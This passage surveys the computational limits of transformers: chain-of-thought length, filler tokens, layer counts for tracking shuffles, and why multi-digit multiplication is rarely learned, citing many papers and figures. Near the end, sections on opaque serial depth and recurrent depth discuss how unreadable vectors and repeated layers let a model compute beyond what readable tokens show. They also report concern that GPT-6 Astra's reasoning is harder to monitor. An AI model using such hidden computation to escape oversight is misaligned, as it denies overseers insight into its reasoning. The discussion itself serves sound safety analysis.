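The bounds can't hold for every kind of transformer, because Chiang and Cholak built a soft-attention transformer that computes parity with no chain. They also describe only the worst case. Still, trained soft-attention models have behaved much as the bounds would suggest. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, using the running parity after each bit as the chain. The networks still succeeded when the chain gave only every second or third value, but not when the gaps were much larger. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote chains for parity and multiplication whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input. It is not yet known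 whether training can find much shorter chains for soft-attention transformers.

### Filler tokens add width

Filler tokens are tokens without content, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. But the dots are the same regardless of what the last layer computed, so they carry no results back to the first layer. The network can therefore process all the dots in parallel, one layer at a time.

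In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens, such as dots, remains within TC0. The dots lengthen the prompt, so the circuit that simulates the network grows, but only polynomially. Filler tokens may still help with problems inside TC0 that require many comparisons at once.

Pfau and colleagues tested this on the 3SUM task, in which a model has to determine whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to a multiple of 10 in every place. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because both columns add up to 10. Attention compares positions in pairs, so triples are harder to check. If the model has filler dots, each dot can add up one pair of strings, and the next layer can look for a third string that completes the sum. A four-layer model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on lists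 of 12 strings with dots. Without them it reached 66%, which was close to chance, even after five times as many training steps. On a second task, which asked for the number of matching pairs in a disguised list, accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a real chain of thought.

The models had to be taught to use the dots. Half of the training examples for 3SUM had all the pair sums written out in place of dots, which demonstrated a method whose parts don't depend on one another. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71%, the same as with no dots. In eight of nine runs, examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning didn't help the network use dots either, presumably because each step relied on the result of an earlier one.

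Amiri and colleagues proved that, under hard attention, a chain made only of dots must be longer than any polynomial in N to solve parity, compared with about N tokens for a real chain. Older chatbots such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from such filler on common benchmarks, but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) measured gains in the newer models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

### Many short chains

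A model can also use more computation by sampling many short chains and taking a vote. Besides their result on chains of constant length, Mirtaheri and colleagues studied the trade-off for longer ones. Their simplest task has two separate paths of L links each, with the points numbered at random and the links listed in random order. Given one end of a path, the model must decide which of two other endpoints lies on the same path.

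The analysis assumes that each step of a chain can look up the neighbours of one point. L − 1 lookups are always enough to solve the task. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly 50%, and taking a vote among any number of such chains does not improve it.

In a harder version, the route passes through a series of d stages, each with a short branch of l links and a long branch of 2l links. The shortest route has ld links, but a model that can't tell the branches apart will take the long one about half the time, so each stage takes at least 1.5l lookups on average. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that one chain with slightly more than 2ld lookups almost always succeeds when d is large. If each chain's lookups are capped at a fixed fraction below 1.5ld, its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially with d, so a majority vote needs exponentially many chains to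 be right two-thirds of the time. These theorems apply to an idealised searcher that looks up one point at a time, and nobody has proved that transformers with a chain are limited in this way.

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small, four-layer transformers on graphs with up to five stages and some dead ends. Models that learned to write out a full search, including wrong turns, found a valid route every time. On five-stage graphs, models trained on examples of direct paths succeeded 11.16% of the time, and models trained on shortest paths never succeeded. A searcher that guesses at every junction finds the shortest route in such a graph once in 768 attempts on average. It would need about 1,770 attempts for a 90% chance of finding that route, and each additional stage would multiply that number by about four.

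Further training can teach a model to write longer chains of thought when its chains are too short. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model trained on direct paths through three-stage graphs and retrained it on its own chains that had reached a correct answer. After four rounds, its success rate rose from 21.16% to 92.02% and its chains grew longer. The model had learned to backtrack from wrong turns, although its original examples never showed backtracking.

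Three open models with 32 billion parameters each, including Qwen3-32B, followed the same pattern on a smaller graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, partly because they used many of them to describe their approach. Voting helped only once the individual chains were that long, and beyond a certain length it was a more efficient way to gain accuracy than lengthening the chains further. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that the best mix may differ for other problems. Liu and colleagues cite measurements by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer chains beat majority votes that used the same number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks.

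### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues generalise from such results. Their Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that for many important problems in machine learning, progress requires more serial computation, and more parallel computation is not enough. They formally define parallel problems as those in the class TC, the union of TC<sup>0</sup>, TC<sup>1</sup>, TC<sup>2</sup> and so on, where TC<sup>i</sup> allows a depth proportional to (log n)<sup>i</sup>. The word problem of S5 is parallel by this definition, since it is in NC<sup>1</sup>, although Li and colleagues use "inherently serial" more loosely and apply it to this problem.

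Liu and colleagues propose that four kinds of task are inherently serial, and the arguments for them differ in strength:

- **Cellular automata**, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a local rule. For some rules, theorists have proved that predicting a cell's later state is P-complete.
- **Many-body mechanics**, or predicting where moving particles will be. Idealised billiard balls can carry out any computation, so a general method for predicting them would have to do the same.
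- **Sequential decisions**, in which each action affects the next situation. Liu and colleagues construct decision problems for which even a nearly optimal choice of action requires serial computation.
- **Mathematical questions.** A school word problem can be drawn as a graph in which some quantities depend on others, and evaluating arbitrary graphs of this kind is P-complete.

The argument about mathematical questions is the weakest, because a typical school problem has only a few dependent steps and a deep network may have enough layers for them. The constructed billiard tables and decision problems show that hard cases exist, but not how often they come up. All four arguments depend on TC being smaller than P, which nobody has proved.

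Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about diffusion models, which generate an image or a text by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. According to the theorem, these steps do not add serial depth as a chain of thought does, even though they happen one after another. If a diffusion model solves a problem with high probability, and the network that removes the noise is within TC0, then the problem is in TC0, even if the model takes infinitely many steps.

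Training teaches the network to predict the clean output from a noisy one, so if a question has one right answer, a perfectly trained network would already predict it at the first step. More generally, the gap between the model's output and its final distribution shrinks in proportion to d/T, where T is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the output. If d is fixed, a constant number of steps comes close enough, and since each step is a constant-depth pass, the total depth is still constant. Experiments that Liu and colleagues cite are consistent with this. In one, a diffusion language model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

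The theorem applies only to a well-trained network with an output whose complexity doesn't grow with the problem. A poorly trained network might still do useful serial work between steps. The theorem also doesn't cover a diffusion model that generates longer text for harder questions, so it leaves open whether such a model could use the text it is generating as a chain of thought.

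## How long an input a given number of layers can handle

The TC0 bound doesn't specify how long a list of shuffles has to be before a network that answers without writing starts to fail, but explicit constructions and trained networks give some idea. The length a network can handle can grow much faster than its number of layers, because it doesn't have to apply the shuffles one at a time.

### Combining steps in pairs

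A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol. An automaton that tracks the order of five cards, for example, has 120 states, one for each possible order. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton for T steps with a number of layers proportional to log T.

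The method is the same as in the pointer-table shortcut. The combined effect of two shuffles is again a single shuffle, and anyone can work it out without knowing where any card is. Suppose one layer can combine two shuffles. A list of 64 then takes six layers:

| Layer | Each position fetches a result from | Shuffles combined at position 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 place back | 63 to 64 |
| 2 | 2 places back | 61 to 64 |
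| 3 | 4 places back | 57 to 64 |
| 4 | 8 places back | 49 to 64 |
| 5 | 16 places back | 33 to 64 |
| 6 | 32 places back | 1 to 64 |

All positions do this at the same time, so position 40 ends up with the combined effect of the first 40 shuffles. Doubling the list requires one more layer, and a million shuffles require 20 layers.

For other automata, each symbol stands for a table that lists the next state for every current state. Combining two tables gives a table of the same size, so the network doesn't have to get wider as the list gets longer. But it does have to get wider as the number of states grows, which limits the shortcut. A program with 100 bits of memory has 2<sup>100</sup> states, so its tables would be far too large.

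Some automata need even fewer layers. One example is a counter that moves left or right along a row of cells and stays in place when it hits a wall. The order of the moves matters, but a two-layer transformer can find the final cell after any number of moves by locating the last time the counter was at a wall. Liu, Ash and colleagues found attention heads that did this in a network they had trained on the task.

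"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports experiments that trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols with the correct state after every symbol as the target. The best of 20 runs got more than 99% right on every automaton, including shuffles of five objects. But the harder automata needed more layers, and training was unstable.

The learned shortcuts were less accurate on inputs unlike the training data. On parity, the networks made mistakes when a sequence contained an unusual number of 1s, probably because they counted the 1s and relied on having seen that count in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state one symbol at a time, kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did a transformer that Liu, Ash and colleagues had trained to write out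 the states. A network can therefore have enough layers for inputs of a given length and still fail on some of them.

### Layers needed at each length

The construction by Liu, Ash and colleagues needs different weights for each input length. It also leaves out residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output in real transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed both limitations. They also gave a version with an exact layer count: 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to run any finite automaton on n symbols, where the brackets mean rounding up. That makes 29 layers for 64 shuffles, and four more for each doubling. By this formula a 32-layer network can handle 64 shuffles and an 80-layer network 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which are larger than the formula allows.)

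A network needs at most 18 + 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ layers to solve connectivity in a graph with n points. It first records which pairs of points have a direct link, then which have a path of at most two links, then four, and so on. Each doubling takes two layers. The first checks, for every start, middle and end point, whether both halves of the path exist, and the second checks whether any middle point works for each start and end.

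According to the formula, 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. However, prompt length would limit the input long before the number of layers did, because the construction needs a blank token for every combination of start, middle and end. That is about 2.1 million blank tokens for 128 points and about 10<sup>28</sup> for 2.1 billion.

These formulas show how many layers are enough when someone chooses the weights by hand, and a trained network may need more or fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million lists of shuffles from A5, of up to 1,024 shuffles each. For each depth, they measured how far into a list the best network was still right at least 95% of the time. The results lay close to the line

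layers = 4.8 log<sub>2</sub> n − 15.8.

On this line, six layers handle about 23 shuffles and 24 layers handle about 313. A list of 64 shuffles needs about 13 layers, fewer than half of the 29 in the construction, but each further doubling of the list adds slightly more layers than it does in the construction.

Making the network wider helped much less. With six layers, widening the vectors from 128 numbers to 1,024 raised the fitted length from about 9 shuffles to 30. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need vectors of roughly 2<sup>49</sup> numbers to match the 24-layer one. The trend is based on only four widths, but its direction agrees with theory, since a network of fixed depth and polynomial width stays within TC0.

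Adding a few layers also extends what a transformer can solve more than writing the same number of tokens does. If the number of layers grows with log n, a transformer can solve the word problem of A5 and graph connectivity for inputs of any length, whereas a fixed-depth transformer that writes about log n tokens stays within TC0. But Merrill and Sabharwal note that log n layers are too few for P-complete problems such as circuit value, unless every problem in P has an efficient parallel algorithm.

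### The best possible accuracy without a chain

A network can fail on some inputs and still be right on most, so *Ceiling of a Task* measures accuracy on a stated distribution of inputs. The ceiling at depth d and size n<sup>s</sup> is the highest accuracy that any circuit within those limits can reach on random inputs of length n. The circuits may include majority gates. Fixing d and s in advance prevents a circuit from storing all the answers.

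The paper distinguishes three degrees of seriality, according to what happens as inputs get longer:

| Degree | Condition | Example | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some shallow circuit is right on every input | Adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60 | 1 |
| Inherently serial | Every shallow circuit is wrong on some input | A5, when almost every list has at most three shuffles that move anything | Almost 1 |
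| Average-case serial | The ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed amount | S5 with random lists | 1/60, twice the chance rate |
| Maximally serial | The ceiling is no better than guessing | A5 with random lists | 1/60, equal to the chance rate |

In the second row, a circuit can pick out the few shuffles that matter and combine them, so it is right on nearly all inputs despite the worst-case limit. In S5, a circuit can count the odd shuffles (those made of an odd number of swaps). This rules out half of the 120 possible results, and the circuit has to guess among the other 60. A5 contains only even shuffles, so this count gives no information. The entries for A5 and S5 depend on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 does not contain NC1.

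The paper proves three theorems, all of which rely on the fact that a constant number of forward passes is still a shallow circuit. The first, called Necessity, covers a model whose chain of thought is replaced with dots, random tokens or a copy of the question before it answers. The original chain then has no effect on the answer, which comes from a single pass over text that a shallow circuit could have produced. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the ceiling for shallow circuits, however it was trained.

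The second theorem, Depth, is about whether a shallow circuit could write the chain. If the circuit's chains closely resembled the model's, the model could read them and answer about as well as before, but the whole procedure would then be shallow and subject to the ceiling. A model can therefore exceed the ceiling by at most the difference between its chains and those of any shallow circuit. The paper measures this difference as the largest gap, over all sets of chains, between the model's and the circuit's probabilities of writing a chain in the set. For a model that always solves random A5 lists, the gap must be at least about 59/60.

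The third theorem, Locality, holds because the model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends. A shallow circuit must therefore be able to find the answer from the question and the finished chain.

Like the TC0 bound, these theorems give no length at which a particular model must fail.

### How far trained networks got

To find actual lengths, the researchers trained small transformers with vectors of 512 numbers on A5. The networks wrote no chain, but in training they received the correct running result as a target at every position. The researchers then measured how far into a list a network was right at least 90% of the time at every position:

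| Layers | Shuffles tracked |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

The comparison covers lists of up to 128 shuffles, so the last figure is close to the longest length tested. On lists of 256, the networks did badly even for groups with a ceiling of 1, because they had not trained for long enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal's line predicts only about 31 shuffles for eight layers, although the task and network width were the same. Their accuracy threshold was slightly stricter, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The length a network can handle evidently depends on training details as well as depth.

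Networks trained to write each running result scored 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced this chain of results, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the chance rate of 0.0167. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, accuracy at 32 shuffles was 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and at most 0.019 without it.

*Ceiling of a Task* concludes that all its results match the theorems exactly. On A5 the numbers do agree, but this is a weak test. The ceiling is only an upper limit, and on A5 it equals the chance rate, so a network that had learned nothing about answering without a chain would get the same score. Groups with a ceiling of 1 can tell the two explanations apart, and there the networks often did far worse than the ceiling:

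- Networks trained with a chain fell to chance when they lost it, even on remainders modulo 60.
- On a group that pairs even shuffles of four objects with remainders modulo 5, networks trained without a chain got a quarter of the answers right. They computed the part of the result that counting can determine and guessed the rest.
- Networks trained on the final answer alone stayed at chance on every group, even with only eight elements to combine.

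One result on A5 itself also goes beyond the theorems. Four-layer networks that wrote only every second running result stayed at chance. Each written step then had to combine just two shuffles, yet networks of the same depth had tracked about 30 without writing anything. Depth can't explain this failure. (On parity, the networks trained by Amiri and colleagues coped with a chain that skipped every second value.)

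The researchers also gave the A5 task to four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, as a puzzle about rotating an object, and included a table of what each rotation does. With four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time when it used a chain of thought. Without the chain, no model got more than 3% at any length. A depth limit can't explain the failure at four rotations, since even the small two-layer networks could track eight. Without a chain, the models also did no better on the groups with a ceiling of 1. The researchers acknowledge that this contradicts their expectation that the chain would matter little for those groups.

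On mathematics problems, the loss was large but its cause is less clear. The researchers tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Replacing the chain with filler lowered their accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60. Qwen3-32B's accuracy also fell by 0.82 on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American contest for strong school students, and by 0.69 on the 2025 problems.

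The ceiling of these benchmarks is unknown. It isn't clear what a ceiling would mean for a fixed list of questions, since a lookup table with 500 entries answers all of MATH-500. Without their chains of thought, the models still solved 13% to 33% of the benchmark problems. *Ceiling of a Task* interprets this as the share that each model can solve without serial computation. The result is better evidence of what the models had learned to do without writing out steps, because a model trained to write its steps may never have learned to do them any other way.

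When the researchers cut the chain short, accuracy tracked how often the remaining text already contained the correct answer. With half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the answer had already appeared for 38.3%. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain did. The paper attributes this drop to the serial work of putting the tokens back in order. That explanation doesn't follow from its theorems. Its appendix also describes two networks that write identical chains, only one of which still answers correctly after the tokens are shuffled.

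### Counting the operations in one pass

Another approach is to count the steps in a real model directly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model the readable points are the tokens, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. Formally, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the network's parameter count.

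Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part | Steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight; set negative results to zero | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four values by weights; add them in pairs, which takes two rounds; set negative results to zero | 4 |
| Output | Multiply four values by weights; add them in two rounds | 3 |

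The total is 9, since the four units in a layer work side by side.

The same kind of count gives the earlier bounds for Gemma 3, which are 4,490 steps for the 26-layer 1B model and 11,662 for the 62-layer 27B model. In 22 of the 1B model's layers, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens. Each of these layers takes 169 steps, including 71 for attention, 28 for the feedforward network and 68 for four rounds of normalisation, each of which adds up 1,152 numbers in pairs.

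These steps are single arithmetic operations, so they can't be compared with steps of reasoning. With 26 layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is guaranteed to handle only 32 shuffles. The figures are also upper bounds. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released gives 5,728 for Gemma 3 1B, about 28% more than their hand count, because it misses some ways of merging operations. Neither number measures how much of the available depth a trained model uses.

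The method is more useful for comparing designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that feeds its last vector back in as the next input without writing a token. If people can't interpret these vectors, the depth grows with every pass, so 100 passes through a network like Gemma 3 1B would allow up to about 449,000 steps. If a model keeps unreadable vectors in permanent memory and continues processing them in later conversations, its number of layers and the length of its text no longer limit the depth.

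### Running the same layers more than once

Recurrent depth means running a block of layers several times before the model produces a token. Twenty layers run four times have the serial depth of 80 layers but need the weights of only 20. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the TC0 bound still applies. If it grows with the logarithm of the input length, a single network can simulate a finite automaton on inputs of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal's network does this by repeating a block of eight layers. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that repeated layers, like ordinary extra layers, add hidden computation before the next token.

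On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Fortune (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*). How much a factor of two matters depends on the problem. If each step has to wait for the one before and no shortcut exists, twice the depth allows about twice as many steps. For shuffles, doubling the small networks from four layers to eight raised the input length they could handle from about 30 to 110, and in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, going from 32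 layers to 64 raises it from 64 to 16,384.

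## Multi-digit multiplication: computable in one pass but rarely learned

For years, language models that answered immediately could not reliably multiply two four-digit numbers. The TC0 bound on fixed-depth transformers does not explain this failure, because multiplication is in TC0, even though the method children learn at school takes many steps. Multi-digit addition is in AC0, so the bound does not exclude it either, although Yuan and colleagues include it among the tasks that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute.

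To multiply two n-digit numbers, a circuit can multiply the first number by each digit of the second, shift the results and add them up. The addition is the hard part, but constant-depth circuits with majority gates can add n whole numbers at once. Li and colleagues showed that sufficiently wide transformers can solve every problem in TC0, so for each length there is some transformer that multiplies correctly.

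AC0 circuits cannot multiply, because a circuit that multiplies can also count the 1s in a string. The product of 1,011 and 1,111 is 1,123,221, and its middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1,011. Multiplying by 1,111 adds up four copies of 1,011, each shifted one place further than the last, and every digit of 1,011 appears exactly once in the middle column. For longer strings, extra zeros between the digits of both numbers leave room for a larger count. An AC0 circuit that multiplied could therefore compute majority, which no AC0 circuit can do.

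Constant-precision transformers, which stay within AC0, must therefore fail at multiplication once the numbers are long enough. This limit doesn't matter for two four-digit numbers, because no column in their product adds up to more than 350, far below the 2,048 at which a 16-bit running total gets stuck.

### 47 × 86, column by column

The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the products in columns:

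| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 4 × 6 = 24 and 7 × 8 = 56 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Thousands | None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 4,042. Each column depends on the carry from the column to its right, so a person works from right to left. A circuit can compute all four products at the same time, and then all the column sums. Working out the remaining carries is no harder than adding a few numbers.

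The middle digits of a product are the hardest to get right. In 47 × 86 = 4,042, the units digit depends only on the 7 and the 6. The thousands digit depends on all four input digits, but the 4 and the 8 narrow it to 3 or 4, because a number in the forties times a number in the eighties lies between 3,200 and 4,361. The tens digit also depends on all four, but estimating the product doesn't help determine it. Longer numbers involve more steps. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth column from the right adds up four products and receives a carry that depends on six more. Changing one input digit can also change every digit of the product, as when 86 becomes 85 and the product falls from 4,042 to 3,995.

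Even a model that answers immediately uses one forward pass for each token of the answer, but the extra passes provide limited help. If it writes 4,042 from right to left, after two passes it has written the 2 and the 4 but not the carry of 8, so the next pass has to compute that carry again. If it writes in the usual left-to-right order, the first digit depends on the carries from all the other columns.

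### Early failures and familiar fragments

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 solved only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers and ChatGPT solved 55%, and that accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers got longer. To test whether the models had simply seen too few examples, they trained GPT-3 on most of the roughly 1.8 million multiplication problems up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 then solved nearly all the held-out problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

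Trained on worked solutions, GPT-3 learned to write out long multiplication for numbers of up to three digits by two, but again failed on anything larger. Some networks start to generalise long after they have fitted their training examples, so Dziri and colleagues also spent $50,000 on 60 passes through the data without written steps. This didn't improve results on larger problems either.

Dziri and colleagues' explanation is that the models match fragments of calculations from their training data. They drew each multiplication as a graph of small operations, such as multiplying two digits or carrying. For every intermediate value, they counted how often the whole calculation leading to it had appeared in the training data. These calculations were much more common in the training data for problems that the model solved than for those it got wrong. Even when GPT-3 correctly multiplied a four-digit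 number by a two-digit one, a size it had not been trained on, its written steps contained at least one error 82.3% of the time.

The link between familiarity and accuracy doesn't prove that the models only matched fragments, because problems with many zeros and ones both share fragments with many others and are easier to solve. Some failures also occurred at lengths included in training, which is a separate problem from failing on longer numbers. GPT2-XL, a smaller model trained from scratch on 90 million examples of up to four digits by four, could not solve problems with three digits by three. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they studied.

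They also argue that errors must accumulate, so that a long enough calculation almost always goes wrong. This assumes that the error rate per step stays the same, but better training can reduce it. When the informal check *LLM Mental Math* first ran in May 2025, no model solved its hardest problem, a product of two nine-digit numbers. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every product right, including that one. Those models may have worked through the steps before answering, so the result is better evidence about accumulated errors than about what a few forward passes can do.

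### Removing the written steps

A network can learn to multiply without written steps if it starts with them and loses them gradually. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 before the answer. They then deleted tokens from the start of this chain, a few more in each round, and kept training until only the question and the answer remained. Accuracy depended heavily on the method of training:

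| Model | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, writing the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4, prompted to write steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4, prompted for answers only | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full chain of thought for multiplying two nine-digit numbers had 246 tokens. After training, the model generated none of them and answered 11 times as fast.

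Deleting 16 tokens per round instead of 8 gave worse results, and so did deleting from the end of the chain instead of the start. GPT-2 Small still needed part of the chain to multiply two 11-digit numbers, but with the rest removed it got more than 70% right at four times the usual speed. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to remove the whole chain to the model's limited capacity. Multiplying numbers of that size involves 121 products of digits, so the network may have been too narrow rather than too shallow, or training may have missed a solution that existed.

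Training on answers alone can also work better than it did for GPT-2 Small. Deng and colleagues cite results for MathGLM, a family of models made for arithmetic. The 2-billion-parameter version reached 95% accuracy multiplying four-digit numbers and 90% multiplying five-digit numbers, without writing out intermediate steps.

### Inside a network that learned

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues studied what a transformer fails to learn when trained only on answers. They used a network with two layers and four attention heads, the smallest that could learn four-digit multiplication when the written intermediate steps were gradually removed during training. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 examples, with numbers written with the units digit first. The network solved every test problem when trained with gradual removal but only about 1% when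 trained on answers alone, and a 12-layer network trained on answers alone did no better.

The failed network learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost immediately, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between. About 81% of its digits were right, but it hardly ever got a whole product right. The errors in the middle still produced a training signal, but accuracy stopped improving and was still at the same level after 60 passes through the data. When Bai and colleagues swapped single input digits, some had almost no effect on the failed network's middle digits, even though the correct values depend on them.

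The successful network computes the products of digits in parallel and then combines them, much as a shallow circuit would. In the first layer, each head picks out one digit from each number and stores information about their product at the current position. For example, at the position of the second number's hundreds digit, one head attends to the two tens digits, and another attends to the first number's units digit and the second number's hundreds digit. Both products belong in the hundreds column. When the network writes the hundreds digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to this position and to a few others that hold the remaining products.

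Bai and colleagues also plotted the vectors in the successful network's last layer and found the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of a parallel one, a pattern the failed network lacked. The successful network therefore represents whether a digit is even separately from its remainder after division by 5, and the two together determine the digit.

Bai and colleagues then got a two-layer network to learn multiplication without any written steps. They attached a simple readout to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the total of each column, including the carry. For 47 × 86, the targets would be 42, 84, 40 and 4. They added the readout's error to the usual training error, and the network reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outer digits first and the middle digits last.

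Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit multiplication, and ten more don't help if the training signal is poor. But the fix depends on someone already knowing how to multiply, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it works only for this task. Their results for training on answers may also be unusually bad. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 Small reached 29% accuracy after pretraining on ordinary text and training on ten times as many examples.

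*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires a network to connect distant digits only because the numbers are written in a line. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, a network with just 321 parameters can multiply by repeatedly applying a rule that involves only neighbouring cells. This shows how much the format matters. But the grid already pairs up the right digits, which the failed network did not learn to do, and repeating the rule adds serial steps. A language model has to find the pairs in a line of text with a fixed number of layers.

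### Why training can miss a solution that exists

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. These steps may not reach a good set of weights even when one exists. There are two theories for predicting when this happens.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, start from sensitivity. For a string of n bits, it is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped on their own. The average over all strings depends on the task:

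| Task | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Report the first bit | 1 |
| Report the majority | Proportional to √n |
| Report the parity | n |

They relate this to sharpness, which measures how much the network's output changes on average when its weights receive a small random nudge. For outputs of +1 and −1, and vectors much wider than the network is deep, they prove that on long inputs

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term,

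where the small term shrinks exponentially with the width of the vectors. For parity, the right-hand side is close to 1. That is the squared change if every output drops from +1 or −1 to 0 and carries no information. However small the nudge is, it does this much damage once the input is long enough. For majority, the bound tends to zero.

This happens because flipping one bit of a long string barely changes the network's final vector, as Hahn found. To compute parity, the network has to magnify that tiny difference, either with large weights or through layer normalisation, and this also magnifies small errors in its weights. The right weights for parity therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which gradient descent can easily miss.

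In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was far lower and barely rose for the majority, first-bit and mean functions. Training sometimes succeeded on parity, and in 39 successful runs with 25 bits, the error suddenly fell to zero just as sharpness jumped. When a network wrote the running parity after each bit, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits, because each step then depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. The theory therefore explains why writing intermediate steps helps with parity even though parity is in TC0.

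The middle digits of a product are sensitive too, since changing one of the input digits they depend on usually changes them. But the theorem doesn't cover multiplication directly. It holds in the limit of very long inputs and for networks with a single output, and it assumes that each position can draw on the whole input, which is not true of chatbots. It also describes the solutions, not how training reaches them. The networks that learned to multiply without steps compute the same sensitive digits that the failed ones got wrong, so sensitivity alone can't explain why only some training methods succeed.

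A second theory concerns how many parts of the input a network must combine to find any clue to the answer. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define the globality degree of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give useful information about the answer. Information counts as useful if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the input length. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if this degree stays constant as inputs get longer.

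Their main example is a graph that is either one cycle of 2n points or two separate cycles of n points each. Given two points, the network must determine whether a path connects them. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n of 7 or more, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each. The amount of training that larger models needed also grew rapidly with n.

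Abbe and colleagues proved that training fails on a variant with three marked points and either one cycle or three. The theorem applies to networks of any polynomial size that start from random weights, including those with enough layers to solve the task, so the limit is on learning rather than depth. It holds even if the network can write polynomially many intermediate tokens, as long as training gives no guidance on what to write.

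This theory fits multiplication better. The middle digit of a long product depends on the exact total of many smaller products, so a few input digits are almost no help in predicting it. They do help in predicting the total, because every digit in the column pushes it up or down. In 47 × 86, each change of 1 in the digit 4 moves the tens column's total by 6, so replacing the 4 with a 5 raises the total from 84 to 90. The digit written in that column goes from 4 to 0 and doesn't follow the same steady pattern. Training on the totals may have worked for Bai and colleagues because the network could learn the effect of one input digit at a time.

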